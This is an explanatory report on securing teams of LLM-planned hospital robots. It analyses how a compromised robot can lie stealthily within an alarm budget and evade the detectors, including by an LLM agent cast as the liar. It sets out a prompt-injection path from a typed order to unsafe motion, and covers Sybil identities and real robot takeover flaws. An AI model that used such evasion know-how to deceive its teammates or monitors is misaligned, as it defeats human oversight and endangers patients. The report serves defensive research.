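The trace should also show how many independent sources support a claim. If A, B and the planner all repeat C's statement, the four messages count as one piece of evidence. If each copy keeps an identifier for the original claim, the software can detect the repetition, and the dispatcher can withdraw every copy and recalculate the affected jobs.

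## How much damage a hidden liar can do to a robot team (2026)

While robot A drives to the east corridor to check C's report, it isn't carrying the antibiotic, so the team has to leave some claims unchecked. *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (Anand and Pappas, October 2026) calculates how much harm a compromised robot can do through these unchecked claims without standing out from the honest robots.

Earlier experiments on lying among language-model agents mostly gave the agents nothing to check. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50. Without any liar, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. With the larger of two models, merely mentioning in the prompt that liars might exist lowered the rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) raised agreement in a similar game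 to nearly 100% with software that discards the highest and lowest proposals, much as W-MSR does. This filter suited the game because the liars pushed towards the extremes.

A filter also needs several values for the same quantity. When only one robot has measured the quantity, the filter has nothing to compare its value with until a second robot measures it.

### The survey team

Suppose the hospital's robots spend the night measuring wireless signal strength in 36 squares, or cells, of a floor, on a scale of 0 to 100, so that the dispatcher knows where it may lose contact with them. This matches the task that Anand and Pappas studied. Each cell has a fixed value, and each measurement returns that value plus random noise. Each robot can take a limited number of measurements, and repeat measurements of a cell count the same as first ones. In every round, each robot sends its map to its neighbours,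 the robots it has a direct link to. Every entry in a map includes the name of the robot that made it.

A cell with one measurement is provisional but still goes into the final map. If a second measurement agrees with the first, the cell becomes confirmed and the map uses the average. If the two disagree, the cell becomes contested and the map leaves it out. An attacker controls robot C and can add any error to its measurements.

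### Two detectors and a definition of stealth

Each robot compares its measurements with its neighbours' measurements of the same cells. The first detector raises an alarm when two values differ by more than a threshold τ. With noise of standard deviation 4, measurements from two honest robots differ by more than 11.1 points 5% of the time, so τ = 11.1 gives a false-alarm rate β of 0.05.

The second detector looks for errors too small to trigger the first. It keeps a running total S for each neighbour and updates it after every comparison:

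S ← max(0, S + |difference| − 6.8)

This detector raises an alarm when S exceeds about 6.4. Honest measurements differ by 4.5 points on average, so S usually falls back to zero. Three differences of 9 points in a row raise S to 6.6 and trigger an alarm, although none would trigger the first detector. Engineers call this kind of running total a CUSUM, and *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) shows how to set its threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate.

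C's attack is stealthy at budget ε if, over the whole survey, it raises the expected number of alarms of each type by at most ε compared with an honest robot. With ε = 1, C can cause up to one extra alarm of each type on average.

This definition covers only these two detectors. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) uses a stricter one, which limits how well any possible test could distinguish an attack from normal operation. A third detector may easily catch an attack that is stealthy against these two. For example, the worst attacks in the survey record values of exactly 0 or 100. An honest robot would record one of these values in about 3% of measurements, and would do so three or more times in 14 measurements only about 1% of the time. Counting such entries requires no extra measurements, though C could evade the count by writing 93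 instead of 100.

### The chance of a check

The verification probability q is the chance that one of C's neighbours re-measures a cell that C measured first, before the survey ends. Anand and Pappas show that, if each check picks a provisional entry at random:

q ≥ 1 − Π (1 − 1/Eⱼ)^sⱼ

The product runs over C's neighbours. Each neighbour j chooses from a pool of provisional entries. Eⱼ is the largest size of that pool, and sⱼ is the number of checks j makes while C's entry is in it.

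If A is C's only neighbour and makes five checks from a pool of ten entries, q is at least 0.41. Adding a link from C to B, with the same pool size and number of checks, raises this minimum to 0.65. Links between A or B and other robots can lower it, because they add entries to the pools without adding checks. With pools of 20, the minimum is 0.40. If C records a value when A and B have only one check left each, q may be as low as 0.19, even with pools of ten.

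### From checks to damage

Suppose C records a value that is wrong by the full range V, here 100 points. If nobody checks it, the map is wrong by 100 points in that cell. If somebody does, the first detector almost certainly raises an alarm and the map drops the cell. The lie therefore adds V(1 − q) points of error on average. It also adds (1 − β)q expected alarms, because an honest entry would have caused a false alarm in a fraction β of checks anyway. Dividing ε by this price gives the number of lies C can afford, and so the approximate limit on its damage:

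total error ≲ εV(1 − q) / ((1 − β)q)

With ε = 1, V = 100 and β = 0.05, C can tell at most about 2.1 full lies at q = 0.5, and the limit on damage is about 105 points over the whole map. At q = 0.8, C can tell at most 1.3 lies, most of which somebody catches, and the limit falls to about 26 points. If q varies between cells, the formula uses the lowest value.

Cells that another robot measured first need a separate term. C has already seen the honest value there, so it can record a slightly different one without triggering either detector. Each of these cells can raise the limit by as much as 6.6 points, so five can raise it by 33, more than the 26 from all of C's other cells at q = 0.8. More checking does not reduce this part of the damage. A stricter τ would, but it would also cause more false alarms.

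C gets the most damage from its alarm budget by telling a few enormous lies, unless q is very high. With noise of 4 points, the formulas in *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* give the following damage for each expected extra alarm from the first detector:

| Error in each false entry | q = 0.5 | q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 31 | 9 |
| 20 points | 19 | 1.5 |
| 100 points | 102 | 5 |

A check catches an error of 20 points 94% of the time, so C triggers nearly as many alarms as with an error of 100 but does only a fifth of the damage. An error of 5 points triggers the first detector in only 14% of checks, but it also does little harm. At q = 0.5, half of the full lies go unchecked, so they are C's best choice. At q = 0.95, hardly any full lies get through, while many small errors do even when checked. Full lies and small errors are equally damaging strategies at a q of about 0.89. The hospital needs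 the second detector most above that level, because it adds up small differences.

### Keeping checks for the end

C can read every author's name in the map, so it can count how many measurements A and B have left. Once they have none, q is zero for everything C records afterwards, and C can lie without triggering an alarm.

Anand and Pappas propose a deadline after which the team discards new records, and each neighbour j reserves Rⱼ checks for the period after it. Then:

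q ≥ 1 − exp(−Σ Rⱼ/Eⱼ)

For q to be at least 0.5, the ratios of reserved checks to pool size must add up to at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If A and B each have a pool of 12 entries at the deadline, they need nine reserved checks between them. For q = 0.8, the ratios must add up to 1.61, which requires 20 checks with the same pools.

A team of four with 14 measurements each could just reach the lower target of 0.5. Each robot needs nine measurements to cover its share of the 36 cells, so A and B have ten to spare between them. To reach 0.8, they would have to leave about ten cells unmeasured. The formula is cautious because it assumes the pools never shrink. If A and B had the same 12 entries and never picked the same one, six checks would be enough for 0.5. The experiments didn't include the deadline, so only the proof supports this rule.

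### Honest robots in the first experiment

The simulated honest robots used Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to choose each action. Four robots surveyed a 6 by 6 grid, each taking up to 14 measurements, and any two robots had a 60% chance of a link. The prompt included a warning that one robot might be compromised but no instruction on how much to re-check. For comparison, Anand and Pappas also ran a scripted team whose robots each covered their share of the grid and used their remaining measurements for random checks. They ran ten episodes in each setting.

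In the first experiment no robot lied, and the researchers tracked entries from the robot with the fewest links. Its neighbours re-measured 72% of those entries in the language-model team, where the formula gave a lower bound of 41%, and 35% in the scripted team, where the bound was 19%. The researchers calculated both bounds from the checks the robots had actually made, so the results support the formula but don't show that a designer could have predicted the 72%.

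It would have been hard to predict how much the language-model robots would check. Across the later experiments, robots with the same prompt made anywhere from 1 to 13 checks per episode. In a test with six robots, the scripted team's q rose steadily from 0.37 to 0.89 as the tracked robot went from one link to four. With language models, q reached 0.84 at three links and then fell to 0.72 at four. A hospital that adds a link can't assume that its robots will use it to check more, which is a good reason to make reserved checks a fixed rule in software.

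### Two kinds of liar

In the second experiment, a program carried out the worst attack from the analysis while trying to stay within a nominal alarm budget. The bounds below include the term for cells that C measured second. The last two columns use the number of extra alarms the attack actually caused, which Anand and Pappas call its spent budget.

| Nominal ε | Damage, scripted team | Bound | Damage, language-model team | Bound at nominal ε | Spent budget | Bound at spent budget |
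|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 63 | 84 | 20 | 23 | 0.43 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 86 | 122 | 59 | 36 | 0.83 | 55 |
| 1 | 118 | 216 | 65 | 89 | 1.37 | 118 |
| 2 | 278 | 582 | 99 | 150 | 3.83 | 279 |

Against the language-model team, the damage at ε = 0.5 was well above the nominal bound because the attack caused more alarms than its budget allowed. Two neighbours sometimes caught the same lie, and the program hadn't accounted for the second detection. The bound for the alarms actually caused is 55. The measured damage of 59 is slightly higher, but the difference is well within the standard error of 16.

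For the hospital, where the errors are matters more than their total. Spread over 36 cells, 65 points averages less than 2 points per cell, which is below the ordinary error of a single measurement. But all 65 points may come from one dead spot that the map shows with an excellent signal, and a robot relying on the map could lose contact there.

The third experiment gave C's role to a language model. Its prompt included descriptions of both detectors, the alarm budget and, in each round, the number of alarms the model had caused. The model told about 12 lies per episode, nearly all at the ends of the scale, and caused 10 to 12 extra alarms from the first detector regardless of its budget. Its damage averaged between 48 and 118 points and was unrelated to ε. The program did similar damage to the same team while causing about one alarm.

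At budgets of 1 or less, the language model's damage exceeded the nominal bound but was far below the bound of 304 to 517 for the alarms it actually caused. A team that counted alarms would have noticed this liar within one episode. That is weak reassurance, because an attacker who controls C could run the program instead of relying on a small model to limit its own lies.

The honest robots also missed an easy clue, the suspicious zeros and hundreds in the lists from which they chose entries to re-measure. They re-measured 68% of the program's full lies and 62% of its honest entries, a difference within the margin of error.

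### More liars and more identities

All these results assume a single liar. If an attacker also controlled B, B could re-measure C's false cell and record nearly the same number. The cell would then be confirmed and leave every robot's pool, so an honest robot would be unlikely to check it. The model's q would look high because a neighbour did re-measure the cell, but no alarm would follow. Liu and colleagues list colluding robots among the threats designers should plan for, and call for research on quorums of independent sensors.

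One compromised robot could also invent fake teammates if the team didn't authenticate messages. In *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces*, Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of eight drones that mapped buildings, tunnels and forests. With eight crude fake identities, one compromised drone left 25% of the space unexplored on average. In the most useful general defence, each drone ignored data from an identity until it had physically seen the drone behind that identity, or until two other drones it had physically seen reported seeing that drone. This returned exploration to normal and, in most settings, also returned the number of false map cells to normal. But when two compromised drones ran four fakes each, 1,386 false cells per map remained, compared with 58 without an attack. Mahesh and colleagues think the two drones vouched for each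 other's fakes, though they didn't test this separately.

The survey model also assumes that C sends the same map to every neighbour. Signatures alone don't ensure this, since C could send A a signed value of 20 and B a signed value of 90 for the same entry. A and B can prove that C lied if they exchange the signed entries, but C can block that exchange if their only connection runs through C.

### Noise and unused alarms

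Setting the thresholds correctly requires knowing the noise's standard deviation. If it were 5 instead of 4, the first detector's false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to about 12%. If it were 3, the rate would fall below 1%, but the hospital would be letting C tell larger lies undetected than necessary. A new sensor or a busy radio channel could cause either error.

Anand and Pappas had each robot keep a trust score for its neighbours, but no robot acted on the scores. An alarm therefore removed a doubtful cell from the map but did not stop C from lying again. The damage bound also leaves out these missing cells. An attacker who wants holes in the map has no reason to avoid setting off alarms.

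Excluding a robot after its first alarm would be too harsh, because an honest robot has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm when neighbours check six of its entries. The chance of three or more is only about 0.2%, so excluding robots after three alarms would rarely hurt an honest one. That limit would still catch the language-model liar quickly, but the program would often stay below it at ε = 1.

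The drones in the study by Mahesh and colleagues did act on their evidence, deleting everything that a discredited identity had reported. An honest drone lost a teammate's trust only twice in 2,350 missions. But drones can compare thousands of map cells as they fly past, while a survey robot has only a handful of checks. Robots with little evidence could pool it by comparing opinions about whom to trust, as in *Crowd Vetting* (2020). They could also give uncertain neighbours less weight, as Ballotta and colleagues propose. Pooling lets C contribute false opinions. The blocklist described earlier limits that harm, but Wardega and colleagues note that robots may block different teammates if some accusations don't reach everyone.

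### Claims that another robot can measure

In a survey, a check is useful at any time before the team finishes the map. A delivery robot acts on a claim immediately, so q must be the chance that somebody checks the claim before the robot acts. With that change, the damage formula can also give a rough limit for yes-or-no claims, where every lie is a full lie. Suppose a false report of a blocked corridor delays the antibiotic by 3 minutes. With ε = 1, q = 0.5 and β = 0.05, C could cause about 3.2 minutes of delay in total.

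Checking reports may also do more damage than believing false ones. Khalid and Min (2026), in *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems*, simulated 3 to 12 warehouse robots whose language-model planner had accepted false reports of obstacles. Inspecting all the reports first caused more extra travel than believing them and driving around the imaginary obstacles. Their method sends inspectors first to obstacles that affect a route, while robots not yet threatened carry on. It avoided at least 60% of the extra travel in 11 of 12 conditions. The exception was a team of three with a false obstacle on every route, where the method caused 65% more extra travel than believing the reports. Every report in these tests was false, so the tests didn't measure the harm of ignoring a real obstacle.

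Claims that affect task allocation fit the survey model to different degrees:

| Claim by C | Does the model fit? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Box 12 is on shelf 4" | Yes | A can scan the shelf, and the box rarely moves |
| "I am outside Ward 2" | Yes, for a moment | A camera or another robot can look, but C may move |
| "The east corridor is blocked" | Partly | A can look, but somebody may have moved the obstacle since |
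| "I can deliver in 2 minutes" | Partly | Others can check C's position now, but its arrival only later |
| "My battery is at 80%" | No | Only C has a sensor for it |
| "Ward 3 has approved a new handover place" | No | No measurement can reveal who gave permission |

For the last two, sending more robots to check would leave q at zero, so the hospital has to rely on records that C can't alter, such as the charging station's log or the order system.

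## Analysing the whole planning chain (2025–2026)

The hospital's order system can confirm whether Ward 3 has approved a new handover place, but only if nobody has altered the system. Every level has the same weakness, since the planner relies on stored records, the optimiser relies on the plan, and robot B relies on what robot A reports. To find out what an attacker could do to a whole delivery, engineers have to follow the information from one part to the next and see what each part checks before acting on it.

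### A map of one robot

Nagaraja and colleagues analysed the whole planning chain of their single ground robot in April 2026. They began with a data-flow diagram, which shows the parts of a system and what passes between them. A server near the robot runs five programs: a user interface, a prompt builder, a program that communicates with the cloud-hosted language model, a program that processes sensor data, and an orchestrator that turns the model's plan into commands. The server also stores the session history and the robot's skill list and standing instructions.

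They then drew two trust boundaries, one around the server and one around the robot. Anything that crosses a boundary may come from an attacker. At each crossing they worked through STRIDE, a software engineers' checklist of six threats: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining more rights than intended). These are the six crossings, with one threat for each:

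| Crossing | What passes | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| User and server | Orders, status reports | An altered report hides unsafe behaviour |
| Server and cloud model | Prompts, plans | Someone on the network replaces a safe plan |
| Fixed camera to server | Video | A substitute feed removes a real obstacle |
| Outside services and server or cloud model | Maps, documents | A false entry says that obstacle avoidance is suspended |
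| Server and robot | Commands, status, sensor data | An attacker replays an old command that is no longer safe |
| Robot and surroundings | Motion, sensing | False GPS signals shift the robot's position |

Nagaraja and colleagues sorted the threats into conventional cyber threats such as stolen passwords, adversarial threats that fool perception, and conversational threats such as prompt injection. Several kinds often occur at the same crossing. On the wireless link to the robot, for instance, an attacker might change commands, disturb the sensor data, or use a sign whose text is sent back to the language model. A network specialist who examined only that link might find only the threat to the commands.

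### From a typed order to unsafe motion

The shortest of the three attack paths in the study begins with an order at the user interface:

1. The attacker types a malicious order. The interface checks its format but can't judge its intent.
2. The prompt builder combines the order with the session's history, the safety instructions and a description of the scene.
3. The server sends all this to the cloud model. If the order overrides the safety instructions, the model returns an unsafe plan, such as driving into a restricted area.
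4. The server passes the plan to the orchestrator without checking whether it is safe.
5. The orchestrator checks the plan's format, matches its steps to the robot's skills and sends the commands.
6. The robot carries them out.

The safety rules are on the server throughout, but only as text in the prompt. No program checks the finished plan against them, so the robot's safety depends entirely on the language model that the attacker is trying to mislead.

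The attack works only if the typed order gets in, the model produces an unsafe plan, and nothing stops the plan before the robot moves. The hospital needs to prevent only one of these reliably. The last is the best choice, because all three attack paths end with the orchestrator sending a plan to the robot, and a check on the finished plan could stop any of them. A filter on typed orders would not stop the two paths that start elsewhere, one with text in front of the fixed camera and the other with an outside service that the cloud model consults while planning.

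The path through the outside service is also hard to investigate, because the cloud model contacts the service directly and the hospital's server has no record of what the model read. The hospital could record and restrict all such requests by sending them through its own server.

Nagaraja and colleagues worked on paper, basing each path on published attacks. They did not test the paths on a robot or estimate how likely they are. The check is also missing because they chose to analyse a design without one. A robot with one of the plan checkers described earlier would have a barrier at the fifth step, and the analysis would then need to cover what information the checker relies on.

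### The hospital's chain, level by level

The hospital has two robots, so its diagram needs a boundary around each and a crossing between them. Engineers can then fill in one row for each level:

| Level | Asset | Entry points | Property to establish | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The nurse's instruction | Ward terminal, stolen login | The destination fits the prescription, whoever gives the order | Order box 12 to the wrong ward from a valid account |
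| Symbolic plan | The list of steps | Model weights, stored notes, signs, outside services | No plan reaches a robot without passing the checker | Replace the planner with a program that writes harmful plans |
| World state | The map, box records and scan log | Databases, map updates, robot feedback | An attacker must alter two separate sources to change a critical fact | Falsify one record at a time |
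| Trajectory | Path, speed and force | Obstacles, sensors, numbers set by the model | The robot can always stop in the clear space ahead | Place obstacles where they do most harm, and delay new plans |
| Task allocation | Who does which job | Robot messages, skill lists | One lying robot can't delay a delivery beyond a set limit | Plant a false claim at each robot |
| Network and robot software | Commands, keys and updates | Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, cloud accounts | Each robot accepts commands and software only from authorised senders | Give a tester full control of robot B |

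The tests assume that an earlier defence has already failed. In the clearest example, testers replace the planner with a program that always writes harmful plans. They learn which of these plans the rest of the system would stop, whether a jailbreak, a backdoor or a mistake produced them. Trying to jailbreak the real planner would only show how well it resists the attacks the testers thought of.

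The rows also need to be read together, because one person may have access to several of them. For example, a technician who maintains the hospital's network might be able to change the map, the scan log and the messages between robots.

Feng and colleagues warn that assessing cybersecurity and functional safety separately can miss risks that arise between software, sensors and motors. In the hospital, the IT department might approve the network and a robot engineer might approve the braking distance, without either checking what happens if somebody on the network changes the distance reading that the brakes depend on.

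### Three checks and one forged record

Suppose the hospital has three checks on each delivery, and each misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, the chance that an attack gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if all three read the same map and miss the same attacks, the chance is 10%, the same as with one check.

Even a little overlap matters. Suppose a certain share of attacks forge the map and get past every check, while the checks fail independently on all other attacks. If each check still misses 10% overall, the results are:

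| Attacks that forge the shared map | Attacks that pass all three checks |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.07% |
| 5% | 5.01% |
| 10% | 10% |

If 1% of attacks forge the map, 1.07% of all attacks get through, more than ten times the share predicted by the simple multiplication. Adding a fourth check that reads the same map lowers this share only to 1.01%. A fourth check that instead reads the tag on the ward door and catches half of the forgeries lowers it to about 0.5%.

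These rates also hold only if the attacker chooses attacks in the same proportions as the testers did. An attacker who discovers that a forged map passes all three checks will forge the map every time, and every attack will get through. An average can hide an attack that always works, so the hospital should report results separately for each entry point.

Independent checks can also stop more genuine deliveries. If three checks each wrongly stop 2% of genuine deliveries, together they stop 5.9% when their false alarms are independent, but only 2% when the false alarms always coincide.

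Liu and colleagues recommend recording in tests how independent a defence is and the size of its trusted computing base (all the parts that must work correctly for the defence to hold). They list guarantees for combined defences as an open problem, because each step can look reasonable while the whole sequence is unsafe. Until such guarantees exist, the hospital has to test its checks together.

### What an end-to-end test has to report

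A test of the whole system should follow the antibiotic to the bedside. Liu and colleagues suggest dividing an attack's success rate after execution by its success rate in the plan, to see how much of the attack survives. They also want every test of a defence to include its effect on ordinary work. The invented results below show why:

| Deliveries out of 100 | No checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
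| Under attack: the planner's first plan names the wrong ward | 60 | 60 |
| Under attack: the box reaches the wrong ward | 40 | 4 |
| Under attack: the box reaches Ward 3 on time | 38 | 45 |
| No attack: the box reaches Ward 3 on time | 96 | 80 |
| No attack: the robot stops needlessly | 1 | 17 |

The checker prevents nine out of ten wrong deliveries. But under attack, the antibiotic still arrives on time in fewer than half of cases, because many attacks now stop the delivery instead. The checker also delays an extra 16 in every 100 deliveries when there is no attack. If one delivery in 1,000 is attacked, the checker causes about 440 late deliveries for each wrong one it prevents.

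Average delays, like average solve times, can hide the cases an attacker will look for. The hospital should report the slowest delivery times and the share of all deliveries that miss their deadline, with and without an attack.

Restarting the robot is not enough if malicious text remains in the session's history, where it can act like the false delivery notes described earlier. Nagaraja and colleagues found that no part of their system kept tamper-evident logs, so after an accident nobody could tell whether an order, a plan, a sensor reading or an altered message had caused it. A recovery test should measure how long staff take to find and remove the cause, as well as how soon deliveries resume.

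Liu and colleagues propose testing attacks in three stages. Researchers first run many trials in a simulator, then check whether the attack still works with real sensors, and finally test it on a working robot. For dangerous tests, Liu and colleagues recommend cages, low speeds and forces, soft targets, and an emergency stop that doesn't depend on the system under test. The hospital could run the last stage at night with an empty box.

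### Where research is thin

The survey by Liu and colleagues gives a rough picture of what researchers have tested. It covers 58 attack records and 61 defence records up to 15 August 2026, and one record can count in several rows:

| Part of the system | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Actions, code and skills | 29 | 46 |
| Task planning | 17 | 22 |
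| Execution control | 5 | 18 |
| Middleware, networks and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| Communication between robots | 4 | 4 |

Middleware, the software that carries messages between a robot's programs, has the fewest defence records per attack record of any part in the survey. Robot teams have as many defences as attacks, but the work that Liu and colleagues discuss there includes RoboRebound and the blocklist protocol for swarms, neither of which was about language models. A hospital that wants to protect conversations between language-model robots therefore has even less to draw on than the count of four suggests.

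These counts also measure research attention, not risk. Liu and colleagues attribute the many studies of sensors and actions partly to the popularity of vision-language-action models and to how easily researchers can build numerical tests for them. The counts may also change quickly, since 30 of the 58 attack records date from 2026.

### Commercial robots under an attacker's control

The attacks on robot teams assume that somebody can take over a robot, which disclosures about robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree show is realistic. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi. The flaw gave an attacker within radio range complete control of the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Makris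 and Finisterre said an infected robot could find and infect others nearby without anyone's help.

AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a security group's record of the disclosure, shows how long such a flaw can remain open. The researchers first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025, and on 20 July the company indicated that a fix might take years. They made the flaw public on 20 September. On 29 September, Unitree said that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon, but on 7 October AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not fixed this flaw.

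The attack used an ordinary software flaw in the Wi-Fi setup and didn't involve a language-model planner, so safety training for the planner would not have prevented it. The Go2 was also one of the robots in the RoboPAIR tests, so researchers have shown two separate ways to control the same product, one through its language model and one through its Wi-Fi setup.

The disclosure supports only part of the insider threat, by showing that an outsider standing near a robot can become an insider. AHA! classified the exploitation as a proof of concept, and the published demonstration only restarted the robot. Neither account reports a real outbreak across a fleet. The next step, in which a captured robot misleads its language-model teammates with false messages, has so far been shown only in simulations.

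The possible spread matters more to the hospital than the first infection, because defences that tolerate one bad robot will fail if the same flaw gives an attacker control of both A and B. In IEEE Spectrum, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised Unitree owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and switch Bluetooth off. A hospital could do both, but many robots need Bluetooth switched back on when staff change the network settings.

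The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two further ways to take over a G1 humanoid, one over a network and one starting within Bluetooth range. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* explains that the Bluetooth attack relied on Unitree's cloud service, which would decrypt a robot's key for any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. Unitree corrected the ownership check in July 2026, but The Hacker News could not confirm any software version that fixed the flaws on the robot itself. These were again conventional software flaws, and neither report describes an attack on a planner's reasoning.

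### What standards and law require

The best-known robot safety standard, ISO 10218 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), doesn't cover the hospital's robots. It covers industrial robots, and its revised first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public. The revision added cybersecurity requirements, but ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that they apply only as far as cybersecurity affects the safety of industrial robots. A hospital could borrow from the standard, but a supplier's claim to comply with it would be weak evidence that a delivery robot is safe on a ward.

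The EU Machinery Regulation is more relevant because it covers autonomous mobile machines as well as factory equipment. It will apply to new products from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, from the German accident insurers' association DGUV, adds that there is no transitional phase. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, machines placed on the EU market before that date must comply with the older 2006 Directive. If the hospital's robots are already in service, the new requirements therefore don't apply to them.

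Several of the new requirements are directly relevant to attacks. The testing company Nemko summarises one as a duty to design machinery so that connecting another device does not create a hazard, and to protect control software from tampering. A robot that anyone nearby could take over through Bluetooth would be unlikely to meet that requirement. Under the Regulation, as published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, losing or regaining a network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. An emergency stop must work in every operating mode, and releasing it may permit a restart but must not cause one. Where machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to halt related equipment that could be dangerous if it kept running. That would help if robot A stopped in a doorway with robot B close behind, but an attacker who could trigger a shared stop could halt both.

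Specific rules for AI in machines will take longer. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, but since a 2026 amendment they no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, says manufacturers should then need one conformity assessment instead of two. The requirements will cover high-risk AI that is a safety component of a machine or is itself a product under the Machinery Regulation. A language model that only decides the order of deliveries might fall outside that definition, even though a wrong decision could send a drug to the wrong patient.

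A robot could satisfy all the rules on stopping, starting and network failure and still drive to the wrong ward. To guard against this, the hospital should write the properties from its own table into the purchase contract, along with the right to test them and a deadline for fixing reported flaws.
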